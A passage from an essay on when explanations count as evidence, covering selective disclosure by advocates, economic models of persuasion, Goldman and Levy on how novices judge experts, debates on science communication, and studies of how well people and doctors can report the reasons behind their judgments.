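These figures don't depend on how the advocate reached the claim, or on whether he believes it. The listener needs to know how he came by the *three findings*. In the nodule case, it would help the doctor to know whether the radiologist looked at two features or forty before citing the border and the growth. A faithful explanation might not tell her this. Someone who formed a belief because of three findings in an advertisement can honestly report that, but the advertiser still chose which findings to include.

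People may not make this correction well even when the rules are clear. In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants played researchers who could manipulate a sample to win approval, and others played evaluators who judged the results. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly.

### Reasons that no search could find for a false claim

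An advocate's selection weakens evidence because it makes a listener more likely to see favourable findings even when the claim is false. The factors of 8051 avoid this problem because the speaker couldn't have found two factors if the number had been prime, no matter how much he wanted it not to be or how long he searched. The same holds for any finding that can't exist if the claim is false. One commenter on *The Bottom Line* makes this point about "rigorous machine-verifiable proof", which the clever arguer can't sabotage, but warns that such proofs take a great deal of work even in mathematics.

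With reasons of this kind, a biased search can leave the listener better off. Suppose that each of ten findings independently has a one in ten chance of being conclusive if the claim is true, and no chance if it is false. A finding picked at random would settle a true claim 10% of the time. An advocate who goes through all ten looking for a conclusive one would succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the listener should want him to search as thoroughly as possible. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, study whether a decision maker learns more from the highest results in a larger sample or from the same number of random ones. They find that selection always helps when the results come from some distributions and always harms when they come from others. An earlier draft of the paper describes two effects when the healthiest patients are the ones who take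 a new treatment. Good outcomes become more common, but each is weaker evidence that the treatment works.

The immunity also depends on how reliable the check is. Checking a multiplication is nearly foolproof, but a reader can easily miss a mistake in a forty-page proof. Suppose a careful expert misses a fatal flaw one time in twenty. She will probably catch the flaw in any single proof, but if an author sends her a hundred flawed proofs, she will pass about five. He can then publish one of the five and truthfully say that an expert has checked it. So for long arguments, it does matter whether the author was trying to prove the theorem or just to get a proof accepted.

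### Rival advocates and full disclosure

Most reasons aren't conclusive, so the usual remedy is to hear from the other side. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In the paper's model, the parties can choose what to show, but the decision maker can verify whatever they show.

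Their first result is that one advocate can be enough if the listener thinks strategically and is well informed about both the relevant variables and what he wants. Suppose she knows that the advocate has the ten findings, is free to show any of them, and wants her to believe the claim. She can then treat each finding he holds back as unfavourable. If six are favourable and he shows only three, she will count the other seven against him, so he does better to show all six. She then knows how all ten came out, and six favourable against four unfavourable gives a ratio of 1.5², or 2.25, which puts her confidence in the claim at 69%.

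A listener who doesn't know how many findings there are can't do this. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition isn't generally enough to help a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It can make up for what she lacks if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance the rivals' own welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and a sophisticated scepticism. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, restate one of the results in a form that is easier to apply: all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known.

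They also show how competition can discourage disclosure. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think the better drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can let customers find out whether its drug will work well for them or tell them nothing. If neither discloses, each sells to 25% of customers. If one discloses alone, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both disclose, each gets 34%. A company therefore sells more by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does, so both keep quiet even though both would sell more if they both disclosed. This changes if each can also disclose facts about the other's drug, because each would gain by doing so.

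Even when two advocates argue opposite sides, it matters how much each can show. Give the advocate in the ten-findings example an opponent who shows unfavourable findings, and limit each to three. Both will have three to show whenever three to seven of the findings are favourable. This happens 82% of the time whether the claim is true or false, so a listener who sees three against three learns nothing about which it is. If the advocates have time to show everything, the listener sees all ten findings. Yudkowsky says courts work on the theory that it's easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, but that many real problems have more.

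A speaker could instead disclose everything they examined, including what didn't fit. This would restore the evidence's full value even without a rival, as long as the listener has some assurance that the disclosure is complete. For this reason, medical researchers register a trial publicly before they know its result. A reader can then notice if the researchers never report it, without relying on their good character.

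### Which claims escape the objection

Reasons that a listener can check give the strongest support to claims that something exists or can happen, however the reasons were found. A working route shows that there is a route, a counterexample refutes a general theory, and a visible crack shows that a bridge has cracked, even if the inspector who found it wanted to embarrass the builder.

How the reasons were found matters much more when the claim is that something is absent. The reasons for believing that a bridge is sound, or that a drug has no serious side effects, are mostly reports of places where somebody looked and found nothing. An advocate can choose where to look. If he tells you about eighty good welds, you need to know how many welds there are and how he picked those. You can ignore how the reasons were found only if the search was complete. For example, you can prove that 8053 is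 prime by showing that none of the 24 primes below its square root divides it, but checking only 23 of them wouldn't be enough.

The reasons given for a diagnosis, forecast or recommendation usually make it more likely to be right without proving it. Whether it matters how such reasons were found depends on what the listener can see beyond what the speaker points to. Yudkowsky notes that if you can look at the box yourself, you can add up all the signs. A doctor who has both scans open can check the border and the growth, and can also look for signs that the nodule is benign, such as calcium at its centre. She then hardly needs to know why the radiologist or the language model mentioned those two features. (Whether people take the trouble to check an AI system's reasons is a question for experiments.) But a chest scan can run to several hundred images. If she receives only the two that show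 the border and the growth, she should want to know who picked them and what they were looking for.

A listener who knows the subject has some of the same protection. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever you dislike. If you already know the best arguments for your own side, he says, your opponent's failure to mention them is no reason to think there are others you haven't heard. The blue stamp on box B is still evidence that you have to take into account. He is much more worried about someone hearing an argument for the first time and from only one side. Patients are often in this position.

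## What can a listener learn from an explanation they cannot check?

The patient has only the radiologist's word for the irregular border and the growth, and only her word that they point to cancer. He can't check her reasons the way someone who can multiply can check the factors of 8051. But he may still learn from her answer that she probably knows about lungs, because people who can explain a diagnosis readily and in detail seem more likely to have that knowledge than people who can't.

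Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how far inferences like this can take a listener. He imagines a novice who must decide which of two apparent experts to believe when they contradict each other. Burge holds that we may accept what people tell us unless we have stronger reasons not to, but this doesn't help the novice, who can't accept both claims and so needs evidence about the speakers. To show how much such evidence can matter, Goldman describes a listener sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The listener might well be justified in believing him, until they open their eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Even if the road is empty by then and the listener can't check any of his descriptions, they have learned that he couldn't see the cars.

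### Judging the argument and judging the speaker

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice can't tell from his own knowledge whether it is true. He calls it *exoteric* if it lies outside that field and the novice may be able to tell. Some esoteric statements use words the novice doesn't know, such as "the nodule is spiculated" (it has a spiky border). Others, such as "the nodule has grown", are easy to understand, but the novice still can't assess them. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and a novice usually can't judge how strongly they support the conclusion either. For example, the patient doesn't know how much growth in a year is a bad sign.

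This puts direct argumentative justification mostly out of the patient's reach, but indirect justification is still possible. Suppose a second radiologist says the nodule is benign, and the two argue about it in front of the patient. The first radiologist has a reply to every reason the second offers, but the second has no reply to hers. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority*. The patient can notice it without knowing whether any of the replies is correct, and can take it as an inconclusive sign that the first radiologist knows more. Goldman is much more wary of treating quickness and smoothness as signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

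Goldman is replying here to the philosopher John Hardwig, who describes a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman agrees that the patient lacks the radiologist's reasons for her verdict. But he thinks the patient can have reasons to believe that the radiologist has good reasons.

The patient has to infer from the way the radiologist argues that she has expertise, and from her expertise that her verdict is probably right. Goldman describes the first step as an inference to the best explanation, which here is that she argues well because she knows the subject. But she might also argue well because she has given the same talk to many patients, or because somebody trained her to speak to them. Explaining and judging are different skills, and the inference is only as good as the connection between them. The radiologist judges with a trained eye but explains with facts that anyone could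 learn from a textbook, so a colleague with a poor eye who had read the same textbook would sound just as convincing.

### What a fluent explanation is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this connection. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, and a listener knows it. Before she gives any reasons, he should be 80% confident in her claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then gives a fluent explanation that he can't check. If a fluent explanation accompanies 90% of her true claims and 80% of her false ones, then

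new odds = 4 × (0.90 / 0.80) = 4.5,

which is a probability of about 82%. If one accompanies 90% of her true claims but only 30% of her false ones, then

new odds = 4 × (0.90 / 0.30) = 12,

which is about 92%. The same results come from counting. Out of 1,000 claims, 800 are true and 200 are false:

| How often she explains fluently | True claims explained fluently | False claims explained fluently | Confidence after a fluent explanation | Confidence if she can't give one |
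|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of true claims, 30% of false | 720 | 60 | 92% | 36% |
| 90% of true claims, 80% of false | 720 | 160 | 82% | 67% |
| 90% of true claims, 90% of false | 720 | 180 | 80% | 80% |

She explains her true claims equally well in all three rows, so the value of her explanations depends on how well she explains her false ones. A listener can rarely find this out, because he would need to go back to the claims she got wrong and see how good her explanations sounded at the time.

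Now suppose the listener learns that her explanation had no connection with her judgment. After she made up her mind, a press officer wrote a fluent paragraph supporting her claim, as he would have done for any other claim. In this case, shown in the bottom row, the listener should drop whatever confidence the explanation added and return to 80%. He has no reason to go lower, because the 80% comes from how often her claims have proved right, and who wrote the paragraph doesn't change that.

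The news about the press officer, like the news that the radiologist had been awake for thirty hours, is a defeater that isn't evidence against the claim itself. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, calls this an "undercutting" defeater, a term from the philosopher John Pollock.

"No connection" has to mean that the explanation would have been just as good if the claim had been false, and many unfaithful explanations would have been worse. A radiologist who looks for signs of cancer after she has made up her mind will probably find more of them when the cancer is there. If someone has counted and found that she explains 90% of her true claims fluently and 30% of her false ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, whether she reached the verdict before or after the reasons. But listeners rarely have such a count. They tend to guess that an explanation is evidence for the claim because they think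 it shows the expert's reasoning, and if it doesn't, they lose their grounds for that guess.

A listener who doesn't know an expert's track record can learn more from an explanation than one who does, but it can also mislead them more. Suppose half of all advisers are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50%, so a claim from a randomly chosen adviser has a 70% chance of being true. Suppose also that an adviser's fluency depends only on which group they belong to. If 90% of the good advisers and 45% of the poor ones are fluent, a fluent explanation raises the chance that the claim is true to about 77%. If instead 45% of the good advisers and 90% of the poor ones are fluent, perhaps because the poor ones have had more practice at persuading people, a fluent explanation lowers the chance to about 63%.

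Asking questions may help, since it is harder to prepare a fluent answer to an unexpected question. The patient could ask what would have made the radiologist call the nodule benign. Walton thinks it is better to question experts critically than to accept or reject what they say solely on trust, and he gives a patient's talk with a doctor as an example. He admits this is hard, because experts have a halo that makes questioning them seem presumptuous.

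### Goldman's other sources of evidence

Goldman lists the experts' arguments as one of five sources of evidence. The others are agreement from additional experts, appraisals of the experts by other experts (including their degrees and other credentials), evidence of their interests and biases, and their track records.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they aren't independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Ten thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is as reliable as he is. Someone who sometimes disagrees can also add nothing. Suppose a second doctor endorses 80% of the radiologist's correct verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for his endorsement is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so the patient learns nothing from it. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".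 A language model that generates an equally good paragraph for whatever the neural network outputs would be one too. If its paragraphs were noticeably worse when the network was wrong, they would be some evidence about the nodule.

The second doctor's opinion is separate evidence only if it had some chance of coming out differently when the radiologist was wrong. He might have read the scan himself, or listened to her reasons and looked for objections she hadn't considered. The patient therefore needs to know something about how he reached his opinion. "I read the scan before I saw her report" is a short process explanation, but it may help the patient more than another paragraph about borders.

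An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports with drug-company sponsors. The gap gives a reader some reason to discount favourable reports sponsored by drug companies, although the companies may have sponsored better drugs.

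Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice can sometimes check a claim later that he couldn't assess when the expert made it. In Goldman's terms, the statement is esoteric at first and exoteric later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If somebody keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, a novice can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if he has no idea what it is. Many of these predictions are also too specific to be lucky guesses. For example, a doctor who names a drug that cures the patient has picked it from tens of thousands.

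An expert can therefore have a track record without giving any reasons, faithful or not. A biopsy makes a radiologist's verdict exoteric, meaning that a novice can check it, and a patient who knows how the radiologist's past verdicts turned out has evidence for a new one even if the radiologist explains it badly. But novices often can't get this evidence. Goldman mentions jurors, who can't look up the past performance of expert witnesses. They may have to rely on verified experts to vouch for others, or assume that people trained by good experts are likely to be good themselves.

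### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't use these criteria in the way Goldman hopes. He accepts that the criteria are the right ones and that people already use them, but objects that in the cases where people most need help, applying them properly takes expertise.

Levy expects well-prepared debaters to seem more convincing than genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A novice can more easily look up whether experts agree, but people who reject the consensus on climate change attribute it to groupthink, and a novice can't easily tell whether they are right. Scientists rely on one another all the time, as a biologist relies on the theory of evolution even if she has no special knowledge of it, and judging how much deference is healthy in a field takes knowledge of that field. Both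 sides of a dispute can also point to credentials. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of the campaigners against climate science. The two sides' interests don't settle much either, since the critics reply that climate scientists need grants and prestige.

Levy finds problems even with track records. You can tell that your new brake pads work, but not that the mechanic was right to say you needed them. (Similarly, if doctors biopsy only the nodules the radiologist calls malignant, the results won't include the cancers she called benign.) In public disputes, experts often disagree about what happened. One study linked the recession of 2008 to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but there is also evidence that overall deaths tend to fall in recessions. Levy sees little hope that anyone else can settle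 which past predictions were accurate if the experts can't.

Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges a question in someone else's field. An expert on the evolution of viruses is trespassing if she decides whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Her judgment is suspect because she lacks the relevant training, and a novice who decides between the experts in a lasting dispute is even less qualified. According to Levy, novices use Goldman's criteria mainly to extend trust they already have. People who trust a university will trust someone with a degree from it. Climate sceptics do the same with their own institutions, and checking credentials more carefully wouldn't change their minds.

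Levy therefore recommends changing people's surroundings rather than giving them better advice. When buyers and sellers no longer knew each other personally, societies developed regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges that partly replaced personal reputation. He wants equivalents for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-supported claims. He adds that this will be hard to do without giving governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

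Levy's argument is convincing for long-running public disputes, but these aren't typical of what people ask experts about. Levy says that a dispute tends not to last if the record is easy to read. The patient usually has one radiologist, with no opponent trying to confuse him, and her hospital can compare her reports with later diagnoses. He would still be extending trust, as Levy says, because he would have to rely on the hospital's figures. But those figures are counts, which are much easier to audit than a judgment about a scan.

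### Should experts explain their evidence to the public?

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken thinks that an expert should usually give her reasons, even if most listeners can't assess them. In *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?*, Gerken (2023) proposes a "Justification Explication Norm" for scientists and journalists who tell the public about science. Under this norm, they should include appropriate aspects of the nature and strength of the scientific justification for a hypothesis whenever feasible, or say that justification is lacking. A report on a new drug might mention that the evidence comes from three large trials, or from one small trial that nobody has repeated.

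Gerken wants this to help people recognise that the claim has a proper scientific basis and accept it for that reason, which he calls "appreciative deference". He doesn't expect it to give them the scientists' own justification. For example, a patient might take an antibiotic because he recognises his doctor as credible about infections. He isn't assessing her evidence, but he isn't accepting her word merely by default either. In Goldman's terms, appreciative deference is closer to indirect than to direct justification. Information about how strong the evidence is also helps people to be about as confident as the scientists are, and so less confident when the evidence is thin.

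The norm requires a rationale because it concerns the evidence for the hypothesis, not how a scientist came to believe it. That seems right when the evidence is public and other scientists have examined it, but the norm is less useful when a claim rests on one expert's trained eye, as the radiologist's does.

Someone with no evidence can say "three large trials" as easily as someone who has it. In an article for OUPblog, Gerken acknowledges that even impeccable science communication suffers if people can't distinguish it from pseudoscience. He therefore asks little of laypeople and more of those who inform them, and he gives the greatest responsibility to society, which should look after the information environment. This is close to Levy's recommendation. Gerken thinks existing research gives reason for optimism about his norm, but admits that researchers still need to test it directly.

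### When experts must give reasons the public can follow

Asking experts for reasons can also change the reasons they give, and even the judgments they make. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops an argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 lectures that transparency can make people less honest. He argues that experts often have reasons that non-experts can't follow, so they invent others when they must explain themselves in public. A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is ill from its skin tone, movement and eye contact together. If she has to fill in a form, she may pick whichever official criterion fits. The radiologist could have produced her answer in the same way, if she felt that "it looked like the malignant ones I've seen" wouldn't satisfy the doctor.

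In these cases, the demand for reasons makes the explanation unfaithful but does not change the judgment. Nguyen thinks it can also do worse damage by changing the judgment itself, since experts may limit themselves to decisions they can defend in public or start to replace their own criteria with the public's. Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities, for years judged them mainly by how little they spent on overheads. This looked sensible to donors, but charities competing for better ratings cut their running costs until they had too few staff to work effectively.

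We can use the figures for fluent explanations to work out what is lost under such limits. Suppose a hospital forbids the radiologist to call a nodule malignant unless she can explain why. Without the rule, she would have made 1,000 such calls, 800 of them correct. If she can explain 90% of the correct calls and 30% of the mistaken ones, the rule prevents 140 false alarms, and 92% of the calls she still makes are correct. It also stops her from reporting 80 cancers she had spotted. If she can explain 80% of the mistaken calls, the rule still keeps her from reporting 80 cancers but prevents only 40 false alarms. Patients who hear her explanations will then find her slightly more reliable than before, and won't hear about the cancers she could not report.

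Nguyen thinks transparency exposes bias and corruption and is sometimes necessary, but that people must accept a painful compromise between its benefits and its drawbacks. He mainly criticizes systems in which non-experts assess experts, often with simple scores. Gerken's norm isn't such a system, and "whenever feasible" allows an expert to say that she is relying on experience. The norm would become such a system if an employer or a regulator turned it into a checklist.

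Nguyen accepts that judging experts by their results interferes less with how they think, but he points out that it works well only when outsiders can recognise a good result. Outsiders can recognise a correct diagnosis once the biopsy is back, but they may need training to recognise a good play or a good education. Experts can also learn to aim for a high score. If the hospital counts only what share of the radiologist's "malignant" verdicts prove correct, she can improve her figure by not reporting doubtful nodules.

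### Can a true account mislead the public?

Stephen John worries about what transparency does to listeners, rather than to experts as Nguyen does. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he used climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. According to Levy, part of John's argument is that many people misunderstand how science works. They may think, for instance, that good scientists never defer to one another. When they find out what scientists actually do, they can mistake normal and justified practice for fraud.

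An accurate explanation of how a judgment was reached can be a misleading defeater, a truth that gives the listener reason to doubt a sound judgment. If the radiologist told the patient "I looked at it for about a second", he might trust her less, even if her glances were more accurate than other people's careful measurements. He can't check her account of how she judged, and even a faithful account is of little use to him because he doesn't know how accurate that way of judging is.

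John's case against sincerity partly resembles Lackey's argument about Stella, the creationist teacher. If a scientific institution's statements are reliable, it may not matter to the public whether each person who delivers them believes them. But honesty could still matter, because whether listeners can rely on a statement depends partly on when the speaker would be willing to say something false.

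Several philosophers have replied to John. Moore (2018) compares his position to that of American doctors in a 1961 survey, 90% of whom would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Moore sees this as a reminder that experts often don't trust laypeople, and calls the attitude "paternalist distrust". Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also reads John as an epistemic paternalist who would permit experts to lie or withhold information to sustain public trust, and rejects this view. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, defends sincerity, transparency and honesty. Figdor argues that science journalism is a case where John's arguments are weak, because journalists are mostly novices in the fields they cover, and if scientists mislead them, their readers will be misled too.

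Another objection to lying for the public's good is that it makes true statements weaker evidence. Suppose a health agency always says that a vaccine is safe when it is, and mistakenly says so for 5% of unsafe ones. Its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20. If the agency would also knowingly call half of all unsafe vaccines safe to prevent panic, the ratio falls to about 2. Anyone who knows this policy should put much less weight on the agency's assurances that a vaccine is safe, including the true ones. The public would be better off with an agency that never lied but made more mistakes, as long as it called fewer than half of unsafe vaccines safe.

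John could accept much of this, because he proposes that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking". The phrase suggests saying something because one would like people to believe it, as the health agency does. His argument is more persuasive against publishing every detail of how experts work than against honesty. The radiologist could leave out how long she looked without deceiving anyone. If the patient asks, she could say that she judged it at a glance and add how often her quick judgments have been right.

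## How closely do human experts' explanations match how they judged?

Psychologists have tried to find out how often real people, like the hypothetical radiologist, give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgments. They can't settle this by asking people, so they test what the judgments depended on. They usually study laypeople by changing one feature of a situation and seeing whether people's choices change. With experts, they more often collect many judgments from one person and use statistics to work out which facts those judgments varied with.

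### Why people say they chose something

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when asked why. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The knit or the weave would be a sensible reason to prefer one pair of stockings to another, but these pairs didn't differ in either.

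In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. About half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, so some of these explanations may have been right.

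Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what cause is plausible, without consulting any memory of the process. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people, they suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked only that the guests weren't people he disliked. The radiologist may do something similar when the doctor asks for her reasons. She recalls what makes nodules look malignant and checks that this one has those features. Her answer would then be a poor guide to her thinking, though she would still have looked at the nodule's border.

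This theory predicts that people will explain themselves accurately when the real cause is the obvious one, and that an outsider could do equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her in four ways. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women's reports of how these details had affected their ratings correlated 0.94 with the actual effects for her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people, who had only brief descriptions of the details, guessed the effects on the intelligence ratings slightly better (0.98) and made much the same mistakes about the other ratings.

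Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also say that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant study found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own thinking.

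A recent set of experiments supports the critics. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options that differed in several respects, as rental homes do, and then report how they had chosen. They compared these reports with computer models of each person's choices. Across five studies, people described their own choices more accurately than informed observers did, which was Nisbett and Wilson's test for real awareness. Both sets of results can hold if people can report how much the rent mattered to them but not that they favour the option on the right.

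### Defending a choice you didn't make

Experiments like the one with the stockings reveal a pattern in a group, but they can't show which individuals gave a wrong explanation, since somebody chose the right-most pair for another reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who did. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

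Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose and less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. The overall figure rises to at most 26% if it includes those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Many participants then explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the wrong face had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman but was shown a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as the woman's smile, when the woman in the photograph they were shown looked solemn.

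Johansson and colleagues named this effect *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but nobody had developed into a research programme. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had seen the switch but were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reviews later experiments and reports that many people still miss such switches when researchers take account of attention, engagement and social pressure. In one experiment, people tasted or smelled two products, chose one, and tried the "chosen" one again after the researchers had secretly swapped them. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even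 when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

In these experiments, independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between people's explanations of their real choices and their explanations of choices that had been switched. If expert explanations are similar, a patient can't tell from the way the radiologist speaks whether she is remembering her reasons or making them up. The experiments don't show how often people get their reasons wrong when nobody is tricking them.

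### What doctors say they weighed

Unlike people choosing between faces, doctors are taught which facts should count in their decisions, and they explain those decisions as part of their job. Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, studied 35 general practitioners around Plymouth in 1993. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer and rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Each patient had 13 listed characteristics, or *cues*, including cholesterol level, age, diabetes and family history of heart disease.

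The researchers then used multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the set of weights that best predicts a doctor's ratings:

rating = constant + w₁ × cholesterol + w₂ × diabetes + … + w₁₃ × personality + error.

The researchers had generated the patients at random so that the cues were nearly unrelated to one another. Other differences between patients with and without a family history should therefore roughly cancel out, and if a doctor gives the two groups similar ratings, the weight for family history will be close to zero. The researchers put the weights on a common scale from −1 to 1. Afterwards they asked each doctor to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each cue had affected the decisions.

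Doctors on average said that about ten of the 13 cues had influenced them, but the regressions detected only about four. These are the figures for six cues that most doctors said made them more likely to prescribe:

| Cue | Doctors who said so (of 34) | Doctors with a detectable effect (of 33) | Median stated weight (0 to 10) | Mean measured weight (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
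| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Family history | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |

Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know all these risk factors matter but can't combine so many of them in their heads. A patient who hears "I'm prescribing this partly because of your father's heart attack" therefore gets a good medical reason that may have had little effect on the decision.

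When doctors said that a cue had *not* influenced them, they were usually right. But about two thirds of all the measured weights were too small to detect, so even a random denial would often have been correct. Nineteen doctors said they were less likely to treat smokers, and some explained this by asking why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves, so the doctors weren't just trying to look good.

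The main criticism of such studies is about how they count the cues experts use. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment* (Beckstead, 2007) points out that researchers usually treat a cue as unused if its weight isn't statistically significant, but a real influence can easily fail this test when there are few cases. In one textbook example with 30 cases, a cue with an effect of the size observed would fail 58% of the time. An analysis of 26 psychiatrists' prescribing decisions found that they used an average of 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0 cues, depending on how strict the test was.

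The claim that the Plymouth doctors used only four cues is therefore doubtful. But the last two columns of the table don't depend on significance tests, and they show that the doctors gave family history a 7 and cholesterol a 9, although cholesterol had about six times as much effect on their ratings. Such averages can hide differences between doctors, and they would have been different if the imaginary patients' cholesterol levels had varied more or less. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out more generally that a mismatch may come from the statistical model or from how researchers ask the question, rather than from a doctor's lack of insight.

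Some people do better when they don't have to put their judgment into numbers. Beckstead describes two studies in which student judges tried to pick the weights inferred from their own decisions out of a set that included other people's. Seven of 11 succeeded in the first study and 35 of 77 in the second. Doctors from the Plymouth study could also recognise their own weights about ten months later. Perhaps they knew how they judged but couldn't express it. However, the researchers had marked the significant cues on the charts (or set the others to zero), which may have made recognition easier. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) tested and rejected both the idea that doctors have insight they can't state and the idea that the mismatch is an artefact of the statistical model.

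In the second study in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 general practitioners had to select the information they wanted to see before deciding. When they stated how much weight they gave each kind of information, their answers resembled what they had looked at more than what had affected their decisions. A doctor who says "I took your family history into account" may be accurately reporting that she read it, but it doesn't follow that she would have decided differently without it.

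Other studies give a more favourable picture of doctors. *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* (2000), a similar study in which 38 Swedish general practitioners judged written descriptions of real patients, rates their insight into their own strategies as good. They had eight cues to consider instead of 13, and most used only two or three, which may be easier to keep track of. Nisbett and Wilson also noted that earlier studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers found some match between stated and measured weights, along with serious discrepancies. They attributed the match to training. A clinician taught that a high score on a certain scale indicates schizophrenia can say, before seeing any patients, that she relies on that scale. To show that she knows more about her own thinking than her training told her, researchers would need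 to compare her answers with what she says a typical or ideal clinician does.

Even the measured weights don't fully explain how experts reached their judgments, though they can predict those judgments well. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish general practitioners and back pain, regressions accounted for an average of 78% of the variation in each doctor's severity ratings. But *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for research of this kind, warns that a regression equation doesn't necessarily show what a doctor was thinking. Two doctors could reason quite differently and still have the same weights.

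Applying these results to the radiologist takes some extrapolation, because the Plymouth doctors read labelled facts from a screen and described a general policy, whereas she looks at an image and explains one verdict. It's unclear whether these differences make her more likely to get her reasons wrong. Nisbett and Wilson observe that people are usually stumped when asked how they perceived or remembered something, though they readily explain their likes and dislikes. So she might admit that she doesn't know how she reached her verdict, unless she feels that the doctor expects an explanation.

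### Good judges who explain badly

Doctors who misdescribe how they reach their judgments could still be good judges. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, best known for studying errors in judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Chess players and fire commanders can meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally can't, however experienced or confident they are.

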